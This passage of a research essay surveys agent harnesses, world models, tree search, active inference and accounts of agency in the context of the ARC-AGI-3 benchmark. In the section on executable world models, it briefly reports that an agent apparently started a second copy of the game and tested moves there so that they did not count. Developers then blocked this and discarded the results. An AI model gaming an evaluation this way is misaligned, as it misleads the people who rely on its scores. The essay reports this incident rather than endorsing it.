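| GPT-5.6 Sol | NVIDIA-labs OO Agents | 85.1 | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* |
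| Claude Opus 5 | AVO | 100.0 | NVIDIA |

The third and fourth rows come from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), whose harness combines a memory system with instructions to write the game's rules as code. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from the official harness to this one added 72 points, while replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in this harness added 35. The harness made the bigger difference in this comparison, but the choice of model still mattered.

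NVIDIA (2026) makes the strongest claim for the system. Its agent, AVO, began as a tool for speeding up programs on graphics chips, and it worked on that task for seven days without a person directing each step. It keeps a lasting memory of earlier attempts, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent repeats itself or stops making progress. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. NVIDIA compares this result with the roughly 30% that the foundation measured for the model itself.

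That comparison can't show how much AVO added. The verified score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is for the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones, and was obtained at a different level of reasoning effort. NVIDIA acknowledges that its experiment doesn't measure the architecture's contribution or isolate the effect of memory. VISTA, with the same model and a simpler design, completed the same 183 levels in 7,542 actions. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source kit for building agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Since such different harnesses all bring the same model close to the maximum score, much of the ability probably comes from the model, provided the harness lets it use what it has learned.

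All these public scores warrant some caution. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show that such a score doesn't require any ability to explore. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes a harness developed mostly on one public game, acknowledges that only the private games can directly test how well its approach generalises.

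Hand-made help can be uneven. The harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% on bp35. Neither game was among the three that the harness's designers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game, although *ARC-AGI-3* describes the result as success on seen games and failure on unseen ones. Two games are too few to tell whether the harness was too specialised or bp35 was too difficult for that model.

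Some evidence suggests that the approach works more broadly. In mid-2026, ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, much as the Duke harness does. Competition entries are tested on hidden games, so the approach worked on unseen games at least well enough to beat the other entrants. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that improves its own harness, and reports efficiency comparable to that of a hand-made harness on two earlier games.

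What the harness supplies determines whose ability a score reflects. A replay program supplies the entire solution, and a hand-written strategy supplies part of it. Retained reasoning adds only what the model has worked out about the game itself. Human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so deleting the model's thoughts makes its test harder than theirs. A code interpreter gives the model an advantage, because the foundation's human testers had neither an interpreter nor a scratchpad. ARC Prize treats scores achieved with such tools as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

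Developers also train models to work with particular harnesses, which makes the two harder to separate. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained. Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 49.3% with Anthropic's version of program-based tool calling but only 40.0% with their own, and they suspect that Anthropic's is closer to what Claude was trained with. A bare harness removes some of the conditions under which a model learned to act, so it doesn't isolate what the model can do.

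## Does an agent need a separate planner and world model?

Most harnesses leave planning to the language model, which writes down what it expects to happen and then picks a move. A planner uses a world model to compare several courses of action before the agent takes any. Engineers have long built planners and world models as separate components, but other researchers think a single network can learn both. Testing plans in a model matters in ARC-AGI-3, where every move counts against the score, because the agent can reject a bad plan using only computing time instead of spending moves to try it.

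### Searching a learned model

The best-known system with a learned model and a separate planner is MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of the game to look ahead. MuZero has to learn a substitute for the rules from play, and it trains three functions together:

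- *Representation* turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- *Dynamics* takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward.
- *Prediction* takes a hidden state and estimates which moves are good and how the game will end.

The hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, moves and results, so it doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

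MuZero chooses its moves by *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) over these hidden states. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, describe four stages, which the search repeats many times before each move:

1. *Selection.* The search follows promising moves through the tree it has built so far.
2. *Expansion.* It adds a move that it has not examined yet.
3. *Simulation.* It estimates how things would turn out from there.
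4. *Backpropagation.* It updates the record of every move on the path with that estimate.

The standard rule for selection applies the idea behind UCB1 to a tree. The search follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · √( ln(N + 1) / n )

Here Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c sets how much the search explores. MuZero uses a variant that also includes the probability its network assigns to each move.

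MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and it set a new record across 57 Atari games. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are sparse. Planning doesn't replace exploration, because a planner can only plan toward rewards that its model predicts, and a model trained on play without rewards predicts none.

Tree search has helped language models less than it helped game-playing networks. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the search counting different wordings of the same idea as separate moves, each with its own exploration bonus. This doesn't happen in Go, where a move has only one form. They prove that if every inferior strategy can be worded in m equivalent ways, long-run regret (the reward lost by trying inferior strategies) is m times as large as it would be if equivalent wordings shared a count.

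Their remedy uses the network's internal activity to estimate how familiar a branch is, much as pseudo-counts estimate how familiar a screen is. Using it in both training and testing raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.96 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.37 for Qwen3-4B, compared with standard tree search. These problems are stated in full at the start, whereas in an unfamiliar game the search would also need a model of the game.

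### Designs with named parts

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) makes the most explicit case for an agent made of separate parts. The proposed agent has six modules.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for the current task |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from proposed actions |
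| Cost | Scores how bad a state is, partly by fixed rules and partly by a learned estimate of future cost |
| Short-term memory | Holds current and predicted states and their costs |
| Actor | Proposes actions and looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost |

The actor can also skip planning and respond directly to what the agent perceives, which is faster. The world model predicts an abstract description of the next state instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

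Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) implements part of this design. Its model learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which showed how actions change a scene. To move a robot arm, the planner tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. The arm picked up and placed objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. But a person chose the goal picture, so the system didn't have to work out its own goal.

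The distinction between such designs and a single network has since become less clear. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that some recent models predict observations and actions together, and that even an ordinary policy can be viewed as containing a model of the world. A world model also needs to copy only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose.

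In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model should propose plans and external programs should check them against the rules of the task. The programs report any errors, and the model tries again. On Blocks World, in which the player stacks blocks in a given order, GPT-4 solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds of this feedback. It solved only about 10% in a version that disguised the same task with unrelated words. An accepted plan is certain to work if the checker's rules are right, but someone has to write those rules, and in an unfamiliar game the agent must discover them first.

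In *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Webb, Mondal and colleagues (2025) divided planning among several copies of a language model. One proposed moves, another checked whether they were legal, a third predicted the next state, and a fourth judged how far that state was from the goal. Together they solved far more Tower of Hanoi puzzles than GPT-4 did alone. All the parts were the same kind of network with different prompts, so GPT-4 seems to have had much of the necessary knowledge without using it in an organised way.

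### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at enough long tasks must have an internal model of the world. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a door, pressing a button and returning to the start, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*, n. An agent has a failure rate δ if its chance of achieving every goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and every state can be reached from every other. The probabilities of moving between states don't change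 over time.

Under these conditions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time, and an observer wants to learn that figure from the agent. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals. One is for the door to open at most k times in ten presses, and the other is for it to open more than k times. The two goals require different first moves, so the observer can tell from the first move which one the agent has chosen.

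| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

A perfect agent switches its bet when k reaches 3. The observer can conclude that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, since at any other rate the agent would switch at a different k. If the goals involve 100 presses and the agent switches at 30, the range narrows to 29.6–30.6%.

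A worse agent's bets still reveal a good deal. Suppose the agent achieves only half the best possible chance of success. It may bet either way when k is 2 or 3, but it must choose the right bet when k is 1 or 4, because the wrong bet has less than a fifth of the right bet's chance in those cases. The switch can therefore come at 2, 3 or 4. As before, asking about more presses makes the estimate more precise, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it does reasonably well at very long goals.

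The result doesn't apply to short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent only has to choose the button more likely to open the door on the next press. It picks the same button whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices put no useful bounds on any of the probabilities, even if it achieves such immediate goals perfectly. An agent with one long-term objective is an intermediate case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that a policy optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about its environment.

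Real agents are rarely reliable enough to meet the theorem's conditions, so Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained on random movement through a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the conditions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Recovering an accurate model therefore doesn't require near-perfect behaviour, at least in a world this simple.

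### From knowing to planning

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true in the sense that such an agent must have the information that a world model contains. But the proof doesn't require that information to be in a separate component, and they say it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. A policy could in principle store a good first move for every goal, and the environment's transition probabilities could still be inferred from its choices.

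The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent is not competent, its choices can be consistent with both a false model of the environment and the true one. An agent in the first minutes of a new game is not yet competent. The theorem implies that the agent must acquire a model of the game before it can become good at long tasks there, but doesn't show how it could acquire one efficiently.

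Even a competent agent may know nothing about rare events. If an action has a particular result once in 1,000 tries, the error allowed for a perfect agent at depth 1,000 is about 0.0014, which is larger than the result's probability of 0.001. The agent could therefore treat that result as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions. This matters for exploration because an agent may need a rare result to reach a new area.

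*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions, so the agent may choose at random and may see only part of the state. The result holds for a random agent only if its failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing.

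The extension to partly hidden states is weaker than it sounds, because the agent needs to understand the odds only for its first choice. After that, one of the best strategies is to wander at random, since these goals have no deadline and wandering eventually reaches every state. The agent may also achieve the goal without knowing it. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delay were penalized, as it is in ARC-AGI-3 and most practical tasks.

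### Plans inside trained networks

To find out whether a network plans, researchers have to look at what happens inside it before it acts. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by reinforcement alone and had no separate model or search. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and used them to predict the direction in which the agent would later push a box from each square on the board. The plan they found improved as the network went through more internal steps. When they wrote a different plan into the network's activity, the agent's behaviour changed to match, which is strong evidence that the network was using the plan.

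Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found something similar in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose network they ran without its usual search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the network's activity on the square of that later move also made its choice of the current move worse. But the network had learned partly by imitating the results of tree search, so its training did involve a separate planner.

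Language models have no such planner to imitate. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented possible final words, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme. The intended ending therefore influenced the words before it, although pretraining only trains a model to predict the next token.

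All three networks were planning in a world they had seen many times in training. The Sokoban agent had played a vast number of boards, and English has fixed rules for what rhymes. None of the experiments shows a network planning with a model of a world it had first seen a few minutes earlier.

### A world model written as code

A language model that can run programs has another option, which is to write a world model for the game it is playing. In the agent described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, the model writes Python functions that take a state and an action and return the next state, and others that draw that state as a grid. The harness supplies tools for three tasks:

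- A verifier replays every recorded move in the program and reports where the predicted screens differ from the real ones.
- A planner, which the agent also has to write, searches the program for moves that complete the level.
- An executor plays the plan in the real game, one move at a time, and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction.

A wrong prediction therefore shows the agent exactly which rule to reconsider. But a program that passes the verifier is only known to fit the moves made so far, and it may still be wrong about a key the agent has never pressed.

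The agent scored 41.29% on the public games with GPT-5.4 and 58.12% with GPT-5.5. During development, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and tested moves there, where they did not count. A copy of the game is a perfect world model, so the agent no longer had to learn one. The developers blocked access to second copies and discarded the results from the vulnerable version.

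### Taking the parts away

The first agent combined a program, prompts to simplify it and a verifier, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested this by adding the parts one at a time to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex:

- The *textual* variant has to keep a written description of how the game works.
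- The *executable* variant must also keep a program that simulates the game, and code for planning.
- The *simplification* variant receives extra prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
- The *verification* variant also has to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and gets templates and checking programs to help.

All four variants could run Python at any time. The textual variant could write a short script to solve a particular problem, but it didn't have to maintain a simulator. The test therefore measures the value of a lasting, separate world model rather than the value of code. Each variant played each of the 25 public games once in every setting.

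| Score, % | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Moving from the weakest setting to the strongest raised the average score of the four variants by 38 points. Within a setting, the best and worst variants were 5 to 14 points apart. Using a better language model and letting it reason for longer therefore made more difference than any of the added parts.

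The program alone did not clearly improve results. With GPT-5.5, the textual variant beat the executable one at both levels of effort. Rodionov suggests that maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game. Simplification helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one, possibly because repeated rewriting disrupts a model the agent hasn't yet got right.

The verification variant came first in every setting. If the four variants were equally good, a given variant would do that by luck about once in 256 experiments, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is much less certain. In the strongest setting, the verification variant scored 4.76% on the game r11l, while the simplification variant scored 100%. One such failure lowers the average over 25 games by nearly four points, which is more than several of the gaps in the table. The verification variant also received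 templates and a fixed program structure, so the replay check may not explain the whole advantage.

Rodionov calls failures like the one on r11l tunnel vision. In runs he excluded after a computer restart, the verification variant spent 1,008 moves on the first level of a game where the human baseline is 61. A world model can make an agent's reasoning consistent without making it correct, and a planner that uses a false model keeps producing plans that fail. A later version prompted the agent to look for overlooked evidence when it had used many moves and lost the level. The score in the strongest setting rose from 74.78% to 82.01%, though Rodionov had also made the game software faster.

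He then ran the textual and verification variants with GPT-5.6 Sol. The token figures below are weighted by price. The human baseline across all levels is 17,135 moves.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Score, % | Levels completed, of 183 | Moves | Tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, extra-high effort | 92.34 | 178 | – | 32 |
| Verification, extra-high effort | 98.97 | 183 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Textual, maximum effort | 95.97 | 183 | 10,111 | 31 |
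| Verification, maximum effort | 98.77 | 183 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, the agent with only a written description finished every level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. This model therefore didn't need a separate simulator and verifier for these games. Adding them cut the number of moves by about a quarter but more than tripled token use. The extra tokens are worth using when a mistake in the real environment has serious consequences, but not when extra moves matter little.

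The public games were already available when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models may have seen material about them in training. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens. A model that remembers a game has less need for a simulator, so the textual variant would look better than it would on a new game. Rodionov doesn't raise this concern about GPT-5.4. Verification beat the textual variant with GPT-5.4 by 5 points at high effort and 13 at extra-high effort, so a separate world model may help more in games that are new to the agent.

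### A record of what remains untested

Verification can only test a program against moves the agent has already made. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) adds a component that helps the agent decide what to try next. Like Rodionov's executable variants, the system keeps a written description and a program. It also counts the outcomes of using a given action on a given type of object in a given context.

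From these counts it calculates how uncertain the next effect is. If m different effects are possible and the agent has made n observations, the estimated probability of effect e is

q(e) = (1 + number of times e occurred) / (m + n),

and the uncertainty is

η = − Σ q(e) ln q(e) / ln m,

which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that clicking a red square can either move it or do nothing. Before the first click, η is 1. After four clicks that all moved the square, it is 0.65, and after twenty it is 0.27. If ten clicks moved the square and ten did nothing, η is 1 again. The games are deterministic, so mixed results mean that the agent's description is missing a distinction. Perhaps red squares beside a wall can't move. The system looks for a feature that separates the two outcomes and suggests further tests where the results remain unexplained.

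With Claude Opus 4.8, the whole system scored 78.4% on the public games, compared with 1.5% for the model alone. Without the counts, it scored 58.2% and completed 12 games instead of 20. In two of the games it failed, the agent repeated similar moves without testing an interaction it needed. Choosing objects at random was no substitute for the counts and often made the agent worse at pursuing its goal. With the counts, the agent still ran some irrelevant tests, because it couldn't know beforehand which unexplained effect would matter.

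A gap of 20 points over 25 games is fairly strong evidence for a dedicated record of uncertainty, at least with this model. The written description also helped. In a smaller study on one difficult game, the system needed fewer moves and tokens early on when it could keep hypotheses in words until it had enough evidence to turn them into code. Courtis and colleagues limit their claims to games with no randomness and a finite set of states. In a noisy environment, a mixed result might be due to chance, and the system would look for a missing distinction that doesn't exist.

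Other harnesses leave more of this work to the language model. *PRO-LONG* keeps a complete log of the game and has a coding agent search it when needed. According to Strands Agents, PRO-LONG used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialised harnesses, WorldModeler and Schema, at similar scores. Strands Agents built its own harness on PRO-LONG, so it isn't a neutral source. But Tufa Labs, whose small open model won a prize on hidden games, had a similar experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* reports that the team found that hand-crafted tools made results worse, and that its gains came from image input and better base models.

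## Could agency itself be a form of prediction?

OPINE-World needed a separate record of uncertainty to help a language model decide what to test next. In *active inference*, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed to explain brains, a single rule covers perceiving, acting and choosing what to test. An agent has a model that predicts what it will observe, and it perceives and acts to reduce the gap between prediction and observation. If the theory is right, exploring and pursuing a goal are both kinds of prediction, and a text predictor may already have much of what an agent needs.

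### Two ways to reduce an error

A person who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Active inference treats revising the expectation as perception and putting on the coat as action. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that an active inference agent assumes it has reached its goal and works out which actions would most probably have led there.

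The *surprise* of an observation is the same quantity as the penalty in pretraining, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave it. To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to consider every hidden cause that could have produced the observation, which is usually infeasible. It minimises *variational free energy* instead, which is never lower than the surprise. In words, the formula in *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* is

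free energy = error in the agent's beliefs about hidden causes + surprise.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sign points to the correct side 90% of the time. The sign points left, which had a probability of 50%. An agent that still believes the odds are even has a free energy of 1.20, of which 0.69 is surprise and 0.51 is error. If it raises its belief in "left" to 90%, as Bayes' rule requires, the error disappears and its free energy falls to 0.69. Perception can't reduce free energy any further, so to lower the surprise, the agent has to act so that it observes something else.

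When an agent plans, it has no observations yet, so it scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, G, and favours plans with a low score. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives it as

G = −( expected information gain + expected fit with preferences ).

The information gain is how much the plan's observations would change the agent's beliefs, on average. The fit is the average log probability of those observations under the agent's preferences. The theory represents preferences as a probability distribution, so wanting to be warm means assigning a high probability to feeling warm.

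The first term produces exploration because it lowers the score of any plan that would teach the agent something. Television static traps some curious agents, but it doesn't attract this one if the agent's model already treats static as random, because no frame changes what the agent believes about anything else. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) separates learning about the present situation, such as where the prize is, from learning how the world works, such as what a key does.

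### A cue in a T-maze

The standard test is a maze shaped like a T. A reward is in the left or the right arm with equal odds, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. Suppose the correct arm pays 90% of the time and the other arm 10%. The agent rates a reward at +1, an arm without one at −1 and anything else at 0. (These are logarithms of preferred probabilities, leaving out a constant that is the same for every move.)

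The cue raises the agent's belief in the correct arm from 50% to 100%, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Entering an arm also gives information, but less, because even the correct arm is sometimes empty.

| Move | Information gain | Fit with preferences | Total (−G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move: cue | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First move: either arm | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
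| After the cue: correct arm | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After the cue: wrong arm | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The agent therefore visits the cue first and then enters the correct arm. Nobody has to set an exploration rate, because the information gain falls to zero once the agent knows which arm is correct.

The result depends on how strongly the agent prefers the reward. If a reward is worth +2, entering an arm blindly scores 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87, and an agent that looks only one move ahead skips the cue. By setting the preferences, the designer also sets the balance between exploring and exploiting.

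An agent that maximizes only reward can also favor visiting the cue, if it plans both moves and lets the second depend on what the cue shows. Its expected reward from the last move is then 0.8 instead of 0. An agent that can't plan this way needs the information term to favor the cue. In a simulated T-maze in *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), a simpler agent without that term rated the cue no higher than the starting square. No agent can work through everything it might discover in a large world, so a bonus for information can replace part of that calculation.

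### How far the agents have scaled

Active-inference agents still mostly run in small environments. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) tests its planner on a T-maze, a maze with random outcomes, and DoorKey, an 8-by-8 grid where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and needs a key to get through a door. *JAXbounce* (2026) offers a Pong-like game as a benchmark that goes beyond the usual low-dimensional tests.

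*AXIOM* (2025) goes further, with an agent that plays ten simple games from pixels. The agent divides the screen into objects and learns types of motion, such as falling and bouncing, and how objects affect one another. It gets only 10,000 interactions to learn each game, far fewer than agents with novelty bonuses needed on Montezuma's Revenge, though that game is much harder.

According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), active-inference agents have often matched classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, but most practical ones need a learned world model and often explicit lookahead. This lookahead takes a lot of computation because the agent has to predict the observations each plan might bring and what it would believe after each of them. So far, active-inference agents have explored sensibly in small worlds, while language models have made much more progress on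 unfamiliar games through pretraining and reinforcement learning.

These results are relevant to active inference as a method for building agents. *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes this method from active inference as a theory of what agents are. The theory could be true or false whether or not the method scales.

### The dark room

Reading the cue is the least predictable event in the T-maze, since each outcome has a probability of 50%. An agent that only minimised its immediate surprise would stay at the start, where nothing happens. Critics generalise this into the *dark-room problem*, arguing that if living things minimise surprise, they should look for an empty, dark, silent room and never leave.

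Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate this as a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its senses. Evolution and experience have given people a model that predicts food, movement and company, so a person finds the dark room surprising and leaves. Animals that evolved to live in caves stay in the dark. In symbols, the theory concerns H(s | m), the average surprise of the sensory input given the agent's model m, whereas a dark room minimises H(s), the average surprise of the input taken alone.

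Thornton objects that this allows almost any behaviour. He imagines camera robots at a football match. They all minimise surprise but have different models. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot does nothing because its model treats blobs as normal. Another recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average surprise in that environment.

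Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that if people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, then they also dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare this with the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people who talk to themselves are reinforcing their own behaviour. Either people don't make such predictions and the account is false, or "prediction" is just a new name for whatever people want.

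*Controlled Optimism*, a reply by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, accepts that goals and predictions are not essentially different. A prediction works as a goal when the agent holds it confidently enough to change the world instead of revising it. A child who expects to be good at mathematics may give up that expectation after poor results, and it then becomes an ordinary belief. They argue that the theory can therefore explain how people acquire and lose goals, while ordinary talk of desires only lists the goals.

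Sun and Firestone's second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, gives a harder case. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they ask friends to watch them. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this one would make the person drink more.

The formula for expected free energy can handle this case. The agent forecasts heavy drinking if it goes alone and less if its friends keep watch. Its preferences give heavy drinking a low probability, so it asks its friends to keep watch. But this works only because the agent has two separate distributions, one for what will happen under each plan and one for what it would like to happen. These serve as its beliefs and desires. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, explicitly say that the theory preserves that distinction. Friston co-wrote both that paper and the 2020 reply.

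Sun and Firestone are therefore right about the broadest claim. An agent's forecasts don't determine what it does until something else, such as evolution, learning or a designer, has supplied its preferences. This isn't a problem for active inference as an engineering method, because the designer can specify the preferences.

A different reply to the dark-room problem relies on curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will leave the room, because exploring now makes later predictions better. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is. They point to terminally ill people who take a trip they have always wanted, although they have little time left to use what they learn. The reply works better for artificial agents than for people, because the designer of an artificial agent chooses the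 time span.

### Language models as unfinished agents

A language model in pretraining also minimises surprise, but it can't affect which text comes next. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) reports that Pezzulo and colleagues consider this a fundamental difference. Living things learn their models by acting and predicting the results, which connects what they learn to their senses and to what matters to them. A passive generative model lacks this loop of action and prediction.

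Kulveit and colleagues see a difference of degree. A model's output already acts on the world when people publish it, follow a plan it contains or pass it to other software. The model hardly perceives the effects, because in 2023 developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of what the old one had caused found its way into the data. Kulveit and colleagues expected the loop to close in three ways, each tighter than the one before:

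1. Text written by one model ends up in the training data of the next.
2. Developers fine-tune a model on its own conversations with users.
3. A model learns continuously from its outputs and the responses to them.

They predicted that a model in such a loop would become more agentic and learn to change the world to match its predictions, even if nobody intended this.

A harness now closes the loop between action and observation within a single task by showing the model the result of each action before it chooses the next. Kulveit and colleagues count learning in context as only a minimal version of this loop, because what happens in deployment doesn't change the weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights in response to the model's own actions, but it rewards success instead of accurate prediction. The skill of today's agents is therefore weak evidence that reducing prediction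 error alone would have produced it. The Sokoban models that learned to predict the results of their own moves come closer to active inference, but they too later trained on a reward for winning.

Kulveit and colleagues also note that a model's output becomes part of its own input, with nothing to distinguish it from the rest. They compare this to a psychiatric delusion in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influences. The network trained on expert play similarly treated its own random pull as if an expert had made it.

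Whether a closed loop would lead a predictor to steer the world depends on what its training rewards. Suppose a chatbot can ask a user a question that gets a "yes" 95% of the time, or an open question with 20 equally likely answers. Even a perfect predictor has an average surprise of 0.20 nats on the first answer and 3.0 nats on the second. Training on recorded conversations makes the chatbot better at predicting both answers, but doesn't reward it for asking the easier question. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* calls such predictors "consequence-blind" and argues that the incentive changes when the model also has to predict the effects of its own output.

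If the training did give credit for only those effects, the chatbot would learn to ask the first question every time, which is the conversational equivalent of sitting in a dark room. To ask the open question, it would also need a reason to value what the answer could teach it.

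## What would show that a system has agency and is not only fluent?

When a chatbot asks a user an open question, it may be trying to find something out, or it may be writing what people usually write at that point in a conversation. The words would be the same in both cases. People who call a language model "only fluent" mean that its output resembles its training data and can be explained without reference to the meaning of the words or to any goal. These are separate claims, and the evidence bears on them differently.

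### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Form is the marks or sounds, and meaning is the relation between them and what a speaker wants to convey, which is usually about something outside language.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and listens until it can predict how one of them would reply to the other. It has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with praise because similar messages received praise before. Then a bear attacks,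 and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't work out what would help because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" to the things they refer to.

The bear is no longer a good test, because a current chatbot will give sensible advice that it could have learned from text about earlier attacks. A better test needs a situation that nobody has described. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 come close, since they contain no words and are scored only on the player's moves. GPT-6 Astra completed most of their levels in fewer moves than the median human tested, which is hard to explain by a resemblance to existing text.

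Astra's result doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim, which is about systems that learn from form alone. They allow that a system could learn meaning if its data also connected the text to something outside it. Developers now train models on images and on the results of the models' own actions, so the octopus is a fair picture of a model after text-only pretraining but a poor one of the systems people use as agents.

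The story also separates understanding from agency. The octopus doesn't know what any English word refers to, but it plainly has a goal. It cuts the cable because it is lonely and wants company.

### Four accounts of agency

The philosopher Daniel Dennett has a practical way to decide which systems are agents. We can treat a system as having beliefs and goals whenever that helps us predict what it will do. He calls this the *intentional stance*.

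Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency in 2009. An agent needs a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings. It also needs norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this last condition because it would die without food.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He thinks those that also search ahead in a model of their environment may act for reasons.

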